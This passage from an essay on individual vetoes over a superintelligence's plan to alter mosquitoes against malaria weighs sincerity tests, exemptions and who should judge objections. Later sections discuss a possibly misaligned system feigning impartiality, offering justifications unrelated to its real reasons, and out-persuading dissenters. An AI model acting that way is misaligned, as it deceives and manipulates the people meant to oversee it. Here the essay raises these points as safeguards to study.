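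Wolterstorff and Christopher Eberle, another of the critics, still expect citizens to look for relevant evidence, listen to people who disagree, be willing to change their minds, and support basic liberal rights. But if a believer does all this and finds no secular case for a law, she may, in their view, support it on religious grounds.

The encyclopedia gives the example of Rick, who votes to criminalize homosexual relations because he thinks they violate an order established by God. Audi's rule would stop him because of the kind of reason he has. A rule that protected basic rights could stop him because of what the law would do to gay people, and it would apply equally to a secular citizen who wanted the same law. Similarly, the designers of a veto could list harms that no veto may cause, whatever the objector's reason, instead of deciding which beliefs are respectable.

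The integrity objection also gives more support to letting the religious objector speak in her own terms than to letting her veto succeed. The political theorist Cécile Laborde argues that a religious person lives with integrity when her own actions conform to her convictions, so the law has some reason to exempt her from rules that would force her to violate them. If a superintelligence alters mosquitoes, the objector herself hasn't done anything her faith forbids.

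A believer with a veto might say it would be a sin not to use it, but she has that duty only because someone gave her the veto. Without it, she could condemn the release and pray that it fails, and she wouldn't be responsible if it went ahead. Once she can stop the release, she may feel responsible for everything the superintelligence does.

### The man who wouldn't make tank turrets

American law has often protected religious people without requiring that anyone else be able to accept their beliefs. A leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Review Board of the Indiana Employment Security Division* (1981). Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, worked in a foundry that made sheet steel for industrial uses. When it closed, his employer moved him to a department that made tank turrets. All the other departments he might have moved to also made weapons, so he asked to be laid off. His employer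 refused, and he quit because of his religion.

Indiana denied him unemployment benefits, but the Court ruled in his favour. It said that religious beliefs "need not be acceptable, logical, consistent, or comprehensible to others" to receive constitutional protection. *A New Standard of Review in Free Exercise Cases* notes that this protection extends to a person's own interpretation of his faith, even if other members of his religion don't share it.

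This rules out a shareability standard, and it goes further than convergence theorists such as Gaus and Vallier, who require that a reason be intelligible to others. If the Court's approach applied to vetoes, the religious objector would pass even if she followed no established religion and her objection covered mosquitoes but not fleas. Someone with an equally deep but secular reverence for insects might not pass, because the Court said the Constitution's religious protection covers only beliefs rooted in religion.

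The Court still had to consider whether a belief was sincere. In a 1989 notice, the U.S. Department of Labor relayed the Court's explanation that Thomas and the claimants in two similar cases had won because of their sincere beliefs, not because they belonged to a particular sect. Membership would make sincerity easier to identify, but protection doesn't depend on it. The only person who holds a belief is therefore entitled to the same protection as a member of a large church, although she may find it harder to prove her sincerity.

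Thomas gave up his job and his wages, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. A veto-holder may lack such evidence. A person who blocks the mosquito plan may lose nothing, particularly if there is no malaria where she lives. The panel could look for other sacrifices she has made for her belief, but a poor person can make fewer of them.

Sincerity alone also didn't settle Thomas's case. The Court held that a state could still burden a sincere religious practice if it had a compelling interest in doing so. It therefore had to decide whether the state had a strong enough reason to penalize Thomas for acting on his belief. The Court has since stopped applying this test to most laws that treat religious and secular conduct alike. Under a veto with a sincerity standard, no one would weigh opposing interests, including the mother's interest in protecting her child.

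The ruling protected Thomas from losing his benefits because he wouldn't make turrets. It didn't let him close the factory.

### When leaving someone out affects others

An exemption frees the objector from taking part, while a veto stops everyone. It's reasonable to exempt someone for a belief that nobody else shares, because everyone else can carry on. With a veto, they have to live by that belief too.

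The difference between an exemption and a veto isn't always clear. A doctor may refuse to perform abortions for reasons of conscience. If a colleague can take over, her refusal is an exemption, and the hospital has little to gain by judging her beliefs. If she is the only doctor within a day's travel, her refusal decides what happens to the patient.

The hospital has good reason to ask the doctor to explain herself, because she may be relying on a medical mistake that a colleague could correct, such as the belief that a drug ends a pregnancy when it doesn't. But if she is simply following her faith, an explanation won't help the patient. The hospital would do more for both women by bringing in another doctor than by assessing how well this one defends her views.

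The effects of exemptions can also add up. In an example from the encyclopedia's article on contractualism, a lawn will survive as long as at least 90 per cent of people keep off it. If more than 10 per cent walk on it, they can ruin it together even though none of them has a veto. Vaccination against an infectious disease often works similarly, because the disease stops spreading once enough people are immune.

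Someone then has to choose who gets the exemptions. According to the encyclopedia, people could reasonably reject a rule that let only a privileged racial minority walk on the grass, because the rule would be disrespectful even if the grass were unharmed. People could object on much the same grounds to a rule that exempted members of large religions but refused a lone believer. If there are too many sincere applicants to exempt them all, a lottery would be fairer than ranking their religions.

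Officials may prefer to make exemptions harder to get. Suppose parents can keep an unvaccinated child in school by signing a form, and 100 do. Sixty sincerely object to the vaccine, and the other 40 sign because that is quicker than a trip to the clinic. The officials then require an interview and a signed statement from a lawyer, and exemptions fall to 60.

The number of remaining exemptions doesn't show whether the new procedure removed the 40 parents who were avoiding the clinic. The 60 parents who remain could just as well be 30 sincere objectors and 30 people with flexible jobs and a lawyer in the family, so officials would have to find out why the others gave up. Officials could instead send a nurse to the school, which would make vaccination as easy as signing the form. Most of the parents who were avoiding the clinic would then have no reason to claim an exemption, and nobody would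 need to judge anyone's conscience.

### Ending malaria one person at a time

Nobody can opt out of the worldwide release. If the superintelligence offered a vaccine instead, anyone could refuse it without needing a veto over what other people accept.

For the five people who block the mosquito plan, the change would look like this:

| | Veto over the worldwide release, with a sincerity standard | Right to refuse the vaccine |
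|---|---|---|
| Extortionist who admits he wants money | Can stop the release | Has nothing to sell |
| Spiteful objector who admits he wants others to suffer | Can stop the release | Can refuse only his own dose |
| Religious objector | Can stop the release | Can refuse, but the vaccine alters no species |
| Person who can't say why she objects | May fail the test | Can refuse without a reason |
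| Ecologist | Can stop the release | Can refuse, but the vaccine creates no risk that the gene will spread |

The right to refuse protects all three sincere dissenters without giving the extortionist or the spiteful objector any power over others. It does not depend on finding out who is telling the truth, which is hard to do under a reason requirement.

But a vaccine may save fewer lives than the release. Suppose malaria kills 600,000 people a year and the release would end it completely. If the vaccine reaches 80 per cent of the people at risk and protects 75 per cent of those it reaches, it prevents 60 per cent of the deaths and leaves 240,000 a year. A superintelligence might raise both figures to 95 per cent, but about 58,500 people would still die each year. They would die because the mosquitoes were left unaltered to satisfy the religious objector.

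Each refusal may also affect the neighbours, because mosquitoes can pick up the parasite from an infected person and pass it on. The extra risk may be small enough to accept if only a few people refuse, but if a whole valley does, a traveller or newborn there could be in real danger.

Children are the hardest part of the vaccine plan. The religious objector who refuses a dose for herself takes the risk herself, but a father who refuses one for his daughter exposes her to a disease that could kill her before she is old enough to have her own beliefs. His refusal is a small veto over someone else's life, so it is fair to ask him for a reason, and perhaps to overrule him if the danger is great.

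The superintelligence may also be unable to deliver some plans person by person. If only the worldwide release would work, the panel can't exempt the religious objector and has to choose between her belief and the children's lives. Scanlon's comparison of burdens then seems a better guide than a sincerity test, because it includes the harm her veto would do to others.

### Malice that passes a sincerity test

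A sincerity standard also, oddly, allows spiteful vetoes. An objector who says, "I want people in malarial countries to go on suffering," passes because that is his real reason for blocking the plan.

A panel could try to exclude him because his motive is wicked. Scanlon would probably resist this, because he argues that an agent's intentions don't directly determine whether an act is permissible. Suppose a dying patient is in great pain and wants the only drug that will relieve it, though the drug will also kill him. Scanlon thinks a doctor may give it whether she means to relieve the pain or to hasten the death. Similarly, if the release really would destroy the world's fisheries, stopping it would be right even if the person who stopped it hated everyone who ate fish.

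On this view, the honest spiteful objector has offered nothing that could justify leaving children ill. The rules could therefore refuse any reason that treats other people's suffering as the benefit of the veto. This resembles Cederborg's limit on preferences for harming others, but it applies to the reasons an objector gives for a veto. It would not exclude the religious objector's reason, because she regrets the deaths and would be glad to see the children protected in some other way.

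The superintelligence could test this by offering everyone the vaccine instead of the release. The religious objector can agree, because the vaccine alters no species. The spiteful objector must either reveal that he wants to block the vaccine too or agree to it to keep up the pretence. If he agrees, the children get the vaccine even if he fools the panel.

A harder case is a man who believes that God sends malaria to punish sinners and that nobody may interfere. He takes no pleasure in the deaths and would refuse treatment for his own family. He is as sincere as the religious objector, and his neighbours may find his belief no stranger than hers. But he would have to block the vaccine too, because he thinks God requires the suffering. A panel that overruled him couldn't honestly claim to be neutral about his religion, since it would have decided that other people's children don't have to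 die for it. He could still refuse the vaccine for himself.

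## Who would judge the reasons, and could the superintelligence help?

A panel of people, a jury drawn by lot, or the superintelligence could decide whether the ecologist's evidence is relevant and whether the religious objector is sincere. The rules could also do without a judge. An objector would still have to publish her reason, but nobody could cancel her veto, and public disapproval would be the only penalty for a bad reason.

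| Judge | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Can check technical claims and hear millions of cases | Rules on objections to its own plans |
| Permanent human panel | Gains experience and can explain its rulings | Supporters of a plan can try to choose or influence its members |
| Random jury | Nobody knows in advance whom to influence | Two juries may treat the same reason differently |
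| Nobody, with publicity | Never cancels a good veto by mistake | Doesn't stop anyone who can live with disapproval |

Publicity might discourage an extortionist who cares about his reputation, but one shameless person among eight billion is enough to block the eradication of malaria. Publicity also puts the most pressure on the people least able to withstand it. A rich extortionist can move away from angry neighbours, but a woman who depends on hers for work may drop a good objection.

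A random jury is a natural way to apply the shareability standard, since its members can say whether they accept the reason. But the result depends heavily on who is chosen. Suppose 1 per cent of people, or 80 million, share the religious objector's belief. The chance that a jury of 12 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11 per cent.

Juries can also disagree. Suppose each jury has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a certain bad reason. If 50 extortionists take that reason to 50 separate juries, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent. Having one jury hear each distinct reason once would be safer.

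That would also save time. A panel that spent a day on each of the 8,000 sincere dissenters and sat for 250 days a year would need 32 years. If the dissenters had only 50 different reasons among them, the panel could spend a day on each reason and finish in ten weeks. But someone would first have to sort 8,000 statements into 50 groups. An AI system would probably do the sorting, so it could influence the result even if people made every ruling.

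### Would an aligned superintelligence be impartial?

A superintelligence that ruled on objections to the mosquito plan would be judging its own case, which courts don't normally let people do. If it wanted the plan to go ahead, it could find fault with every reason, and its arguments might be too clever for anyone to answer.

A defender could reply that the rule exists for judges who have something to gain. A judge who owns shares in a company may rule in its favour to make money. An aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably pursues what people want it to pursue, would gain nothing by winning the dispute. If the ecologist had found a flaw in the plan, the system would try to identify it.

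This reply assumes that the system is aligned, although the veto exists partly to protect people in case it isn't. A misaligned system could also claim to be impartial.

The reply also assumes that an aligned system would have no preference about the result. But if it cares about what people care about, it wants children to stop dying of malaria, and it proposed the release because it thought this was the best way to save them. It would be in much the same position as a doctor who had spent his career fighting malaria. The doctor's motives would be admirable, but the religious objector could fairly ask for a different judge.

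Good motives don't prevent mistakes either. If the superintelligence overlooked the danger to other insects because it designed the gene using a faulty model of how genes spread, it may dismiss the ecologist's evidence because it is still using that model. A judge who knows far less might catch the error by asking someone else.

A human panel has similar problems. Its members want malaria to end too, and they may need the superintelligence to explain the genetics. To be independent, the panel would need advice from scientists who had no part in the plan, or from an AI system built by a different organization.

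### Fred, who says he wants to protect people

A superintelligence might have a great advantage over any panel because it could find out why people object instead of relying on what they say. Yudkowsky describes how this might work in his example of Fred, the would-be killer who would disown his hatred.

In an example from Yudkowsky, Fred decides to murder Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts other people and has to be stopped. Looking inside Fred's mind would show that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the murder as part of what Fred really wants.

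Fred may believe the reason he gives, since people are often wrong about their own motives. He could pass a lie detector test and still fail the sincerity standard.

To turn the example into a veto, suppose Fred blocks an operation that would save Steve's life, and says that Steve will hurt people if he recovers. A system that saw Fred's hatred could cancel the veto on the grounds that Fred himself would disown it. But Fred's hatred is no evidence of whether Steve is dangerous, so someone would still have to check.

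The argument also relies on Fred's own belief that hatred is wrong. A spiteful objector who is proud of his hatred might see nothing to disown. The system could expose his hatred but would need another ground for overruling him, such as a rule against treating other people's suffering as a benefit.

Reading motives would work better on the extortionist, because the system could determine whether he would still block the plan if nobody could pay him. It could also help the inarticulate objector by finding a forgotten memory behind her unease, such as one of dead fish in a river after officials sprayed her village.

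### Would anyone still need to speak?

A system that could do all this might not need people to state their vetoes. Before proposing anything, it could predict the ecologist's objection and switch to a gene that dies out.

Yudkowsky thought people shouldn't overrule one another's objections in the name of their deeper wishes, because people are too bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of meddling for their supposed good. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protests. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence needed different precautions. For instance, a young system that found humanity's wishes too chaotic to predict should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. By the same logic, a system that wasn't sure why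 someone objected would have to leave her veto in place.

Even with that precaution, people would lose a good deal if the system inferred their reasons instead of asking for them, most obviously their privacy. An objector who states a reason reveals only what she chooses to. To replace vetoes entirely, the system would have to examine eight billion minds, including those of people who object to nothing, and it would learn about their debts, affairs and private doubts.

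An objector also chooses which of her motives to stand behind. Suppose the religious objector believes species are sacred and is also afraid of insects. If the system decided that fear was the stronger motive, it might offer her better window screens. She could reply that she has spent years trying not to act on her fear, and that her belief is the reason she wants people to respond to.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) raises a similar problem about inferring values from choices. A person who puts her career before her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Economists have tried to correct for this by leaving out choices that people make under conditions such as addiction. But somebody has to decide which conditions disqualify a choice, and they can't work that out from the choices alone. A system that read minds would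 have much more evidence, but it would still have to decide which of a person's impulses counted as her values.

Letting the superintelligence infer people's reasons would have one especially serious drawback, the loss of a check that doesn't depend on the system. If a million people said no and the superintelligence claimed that nobody objected, everyone could see that something was wrong. But nobody else could test a claim that those million people agree deep down. People need a veto most when the system isn't trustworthy, and its inferences about their reasons would be unreliable then.

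With an objector's permission, the superintelligence could instead privately show her the reason it had inferred and let her adopt or reject it. This would help an objector who struggles to put her reasons into words, without letting the system overrule her. It would not help with the extortionist, who would refuse.

### What AI can do for someone who wants to object

Today's AI systems have to work with what people write. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested one called the Habermas Machine. People wrote short opinions on a political question, and the system drafted a statement for the group, then revised it in response to their criticisms. The whole project had 5,734 participants, and people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*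 (2026), a little over 56 per cent did so.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* how the system chooses a statement. One language model drafts many candidates (for example, 32), and another predicts how each group member would rank them. The system then counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winner. The initial statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many people held them, but the revised ones tended to give minority opinions extra weight.

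That is encouraging for dissenters, but the predicted votes are a weak point. Tessler and Evans's team warn that the model may mispredict the votes of people who struggle to express themselves or who don't write standard English, which would tilt the result towards everyone else. They suggest letting people see and correct their predicted votes, and having the system ask questions when a prediction is uncertain.

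The groups in the 2024 study had at most five members. The 2026 paper proposes reaching 1,000 people with 100 tables of ten. The system would combine the tables' statements into ten, then into one. People could check each step, but the religious objector's belief could be dropped in any of the three rounds of drafting. Humanity might endorse a statement that malaria is terrible and that safety matters, which she could accept even though it left out her objection.

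That problem comes from the goal of agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's (2025) argument that a system built to maximize consensus may undermine the free discussion it is meant to support. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different problem. People have little time to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, so it has AI representatives deliberate for them. Representatives could save the ecologist a lot of work, but they would bring back the problem of inferred reasons if they kept arguing after she stopped checking what they said.

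### Turning reasons into principles

Other researchers have used AI to sort large numbers of stated reasons, as a panel with 8,000 objections would need to do. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) looks at which principles people think an AI should follow. Earlier work had guessed these principles from people's choices between pairs of AI answers, and this study also used the reasons people had written for their choices.

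In one of their examples, a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two possible answers both politely ask what this means. The person judging them prefers the longer one because she thinks the shorter one is snarky for asking the user to rephrase the question in English. Someone who saw only her choice might naturally guess that she likes detail.

Their method has a language model rewrite each reason as a general principle, group similar principles and summarize each group. It then tests how well each summary predicts people's choices. Half of their final list came from these principles and half from general statements about how AI should behave, which other people had written for a separate survey.

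Of 51 people who compared this list with one based only on choices, 41 preferred it for themselves. But the general statements probably explain much of the difference, since many people said they liked the list's attention to safety, ethics or fairness, which were rare themes in the written reasons. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and had no clear preference for either list's.

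The method would also need changes before anyone used it on vetoes. It gives lower scores to principles that are seldom relevant, which makes sense for a list of ten but could discard an objection that only an ecologist had thought of. Rewriting a reason in general terms can also remove the part that someone could check, as when a fisherman's claim that the release will ruin the north end of his lake becomes "protect the environment."

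### When the AI speaks for you

An objector who fears her neighbours might want an AI system to present her view without naming her. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tried this with 96 people in 24 groups. In each group, three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them discussed workplace decisions such as whom to promote. In some discussions, an AI system regularly raised its own arguments against the majority. In others, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion.

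In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee and Lee (2026) found that juniors took part more when they could send messages through the AI, but felt less safe and less satisfied. Lee and Lee explain that the seniors discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine, so the juniors felt ignored. When the AI made only its own arguments, juniors were more satisfied and felt less isolated. Neither version had much effect on decisions, which matched the seniors' preference in 80 per cent of cases overall.

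The experiment was small, and it tested an AI that hid the dissenter completely. An objector who signed a statement that an AI had helped her write might be taken more seriously. Still, the experiment suggests that people may give an argument less weight if they think nobody holds it. A panel could avoid this by confirming that a real person had made the objection, without publishing her name.

AI help could also make objections sound alike. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six language models would continue a text in its original dialect. All six tended to prefer standard American English, even after a passage in African American English. The experiment measured the models' preferences, so it doesn't prove that people who write with AI sound the same. But if a model standardized the fisherman's language, it could remove details that would help a panel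 recognize what he knew. It would also make him harder to distinguish from an extortionist whose objection came from the same model.

### Can a language model judge an objection fairly?

Companies and researchers already use language models to grade answers and compare arguments, but many experiments have found biases in the models' judgments that would matter at a hearing.

Some biases in language models concern dialect. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English versions of the same meaning. Three models rated the tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness, and rated the African American English versions worse. The gap grew when a model saw both versions together, and telling it which dialect was which made the bias worse. *From a River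 in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports a similar penalty for African American English and Nigerian Pidgin in all ten models it tested on judgements about housing. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, studied reward models, which developers use to teach AI systems what people like. On average, these matched human preferences 4 per cent less accurately when the texts were in African American English.

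No model had to rule on an argument in these experiments, but the finding about side-by-side comparison is worrying because the judge at a hearing would read a farmer's objection next to the superintelligence's polished reply.

Style can affect a judge's verdict even when dialect doesn't. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites research in which AI judges preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight AI judges and found that the weakest changed 32 per cent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Stronger judges did better, but one of the best still changed 14.7 per cent. Judges also tended to favour answers padded with harmless filler, though this bias was smaller in stronger models. A superintelligence might not have these faults, but a trend among eight models on one set of questions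 can't establish that.

A dissenter has more to fear from a judge's bias towards the majority view. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this among the known biases of AI judges, which may favour that view whether or not it is correct. Nearly everyone wants the mosquito plan, so a judge with this bias would start out against all five objectors.

Models can have political leanings as well. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three AI judges with different leanings to score a left-wing text, a right-wing text and one meant to be balanced. On a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning, the average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5. The judges distinguished left from right, but they placed the balanced text somewhat to the left. The text may have leaned that way. If it didn't, the three judges shared a bias, and comparing their scores would not have revealed it.

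Shared errors also limit what a panel of AI judges can do. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority voting did not reliably improve accuracy because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. It models this with a correlation that runs from 0, when judges err independently, to 1, when they all err on the same cases. Suppose that each judge is right 80 per cent of the time. The model then gives these results for a majority vote:

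| Number of judges | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 82% |
| Very many | Almost 100% | 83% |

Adding a thousand copies of the same system would therefore achieve little. A few judges likely to make different mistakes, such as a biologist, a farmer and an AI system with different training, could achieve more.

### Would the judge's own reasons be sincere?

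If a superintelligence rejected the ecologist's veto, she would expect it to explain why. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested how well current models can defend their decisions. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clear answer. An AI judge identified the type of argument each model used, such as an appeal to consequences, and asked the questions such an argument invites. Two AI judges then scored the replies, and a person settled disagreements about whether a reply had failed.

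Most models did well. Some part of the defence failed in 18.2 per cent of the scored cases, and two models accounted for about two thirds of those failures. They rarely contradicted themselves, and more often weakened their claims when questioned.

The researchers also compared the reasoning a model wrote before deciding with the justification it gave afterwards. Among the eight models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning and the justification used different types of argument in at least one dilemma in five. Appeals to consequences were about twice as common in the justifications, perhaps because they are easier to defend briefly. For two of the models, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning, and even a full written record may not show what produced the decision.

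A superintelligence could therefore give the ecologist an excellent argument that had little to do with why it rejected her veto. In the American census case, the court ruled against an official for giving a reason that was not the real one. If the rules require objectors to be sincere, it would be odd to exempt the judge, but a judge's written reasoning would not be enough to prove its sincerity.

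### Talking people out of objecting

A system that helps people state their objections will also be good at answering them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated how far they agreed with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and could earn up to £1,000 in prizes.

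On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Across the first two experiments, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group. In a later experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

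The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they gave. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

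These people were paid to discuss public policy with a stranger, and a deeply religious woman may be much harder to persuade. But a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than these systems and would have a reason to keep trying. If it won over 48 per cent of the 8,000 sincere dissenters, 4,160 vetoes would remain, and any one of them could stop the plan. The last few objectors, including any who were right, would face the most pressure.

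Persuasion can help the person objecting. If she opposes the plan because she thinks the altered insects carry a new disease, she is better off learning that they don't. But she might also give in because the superintelligence makes more claims than she can check. The rules could limit it to short written answers, give her time to show them to someone she trusts, and provide a separate AI system to help her draft her objection. They could also forbid the superintelligence to contact her again once she says she has heard enough.

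An objector who withdraws her veto after one conversation might want it back months later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A few weeks might therefore be too short a wait before she confirms her withdrawal. The rules could require five months, but if malaria kills 600,000 people a year and hers is the only veto left, about 250,000 people would die during the wait.
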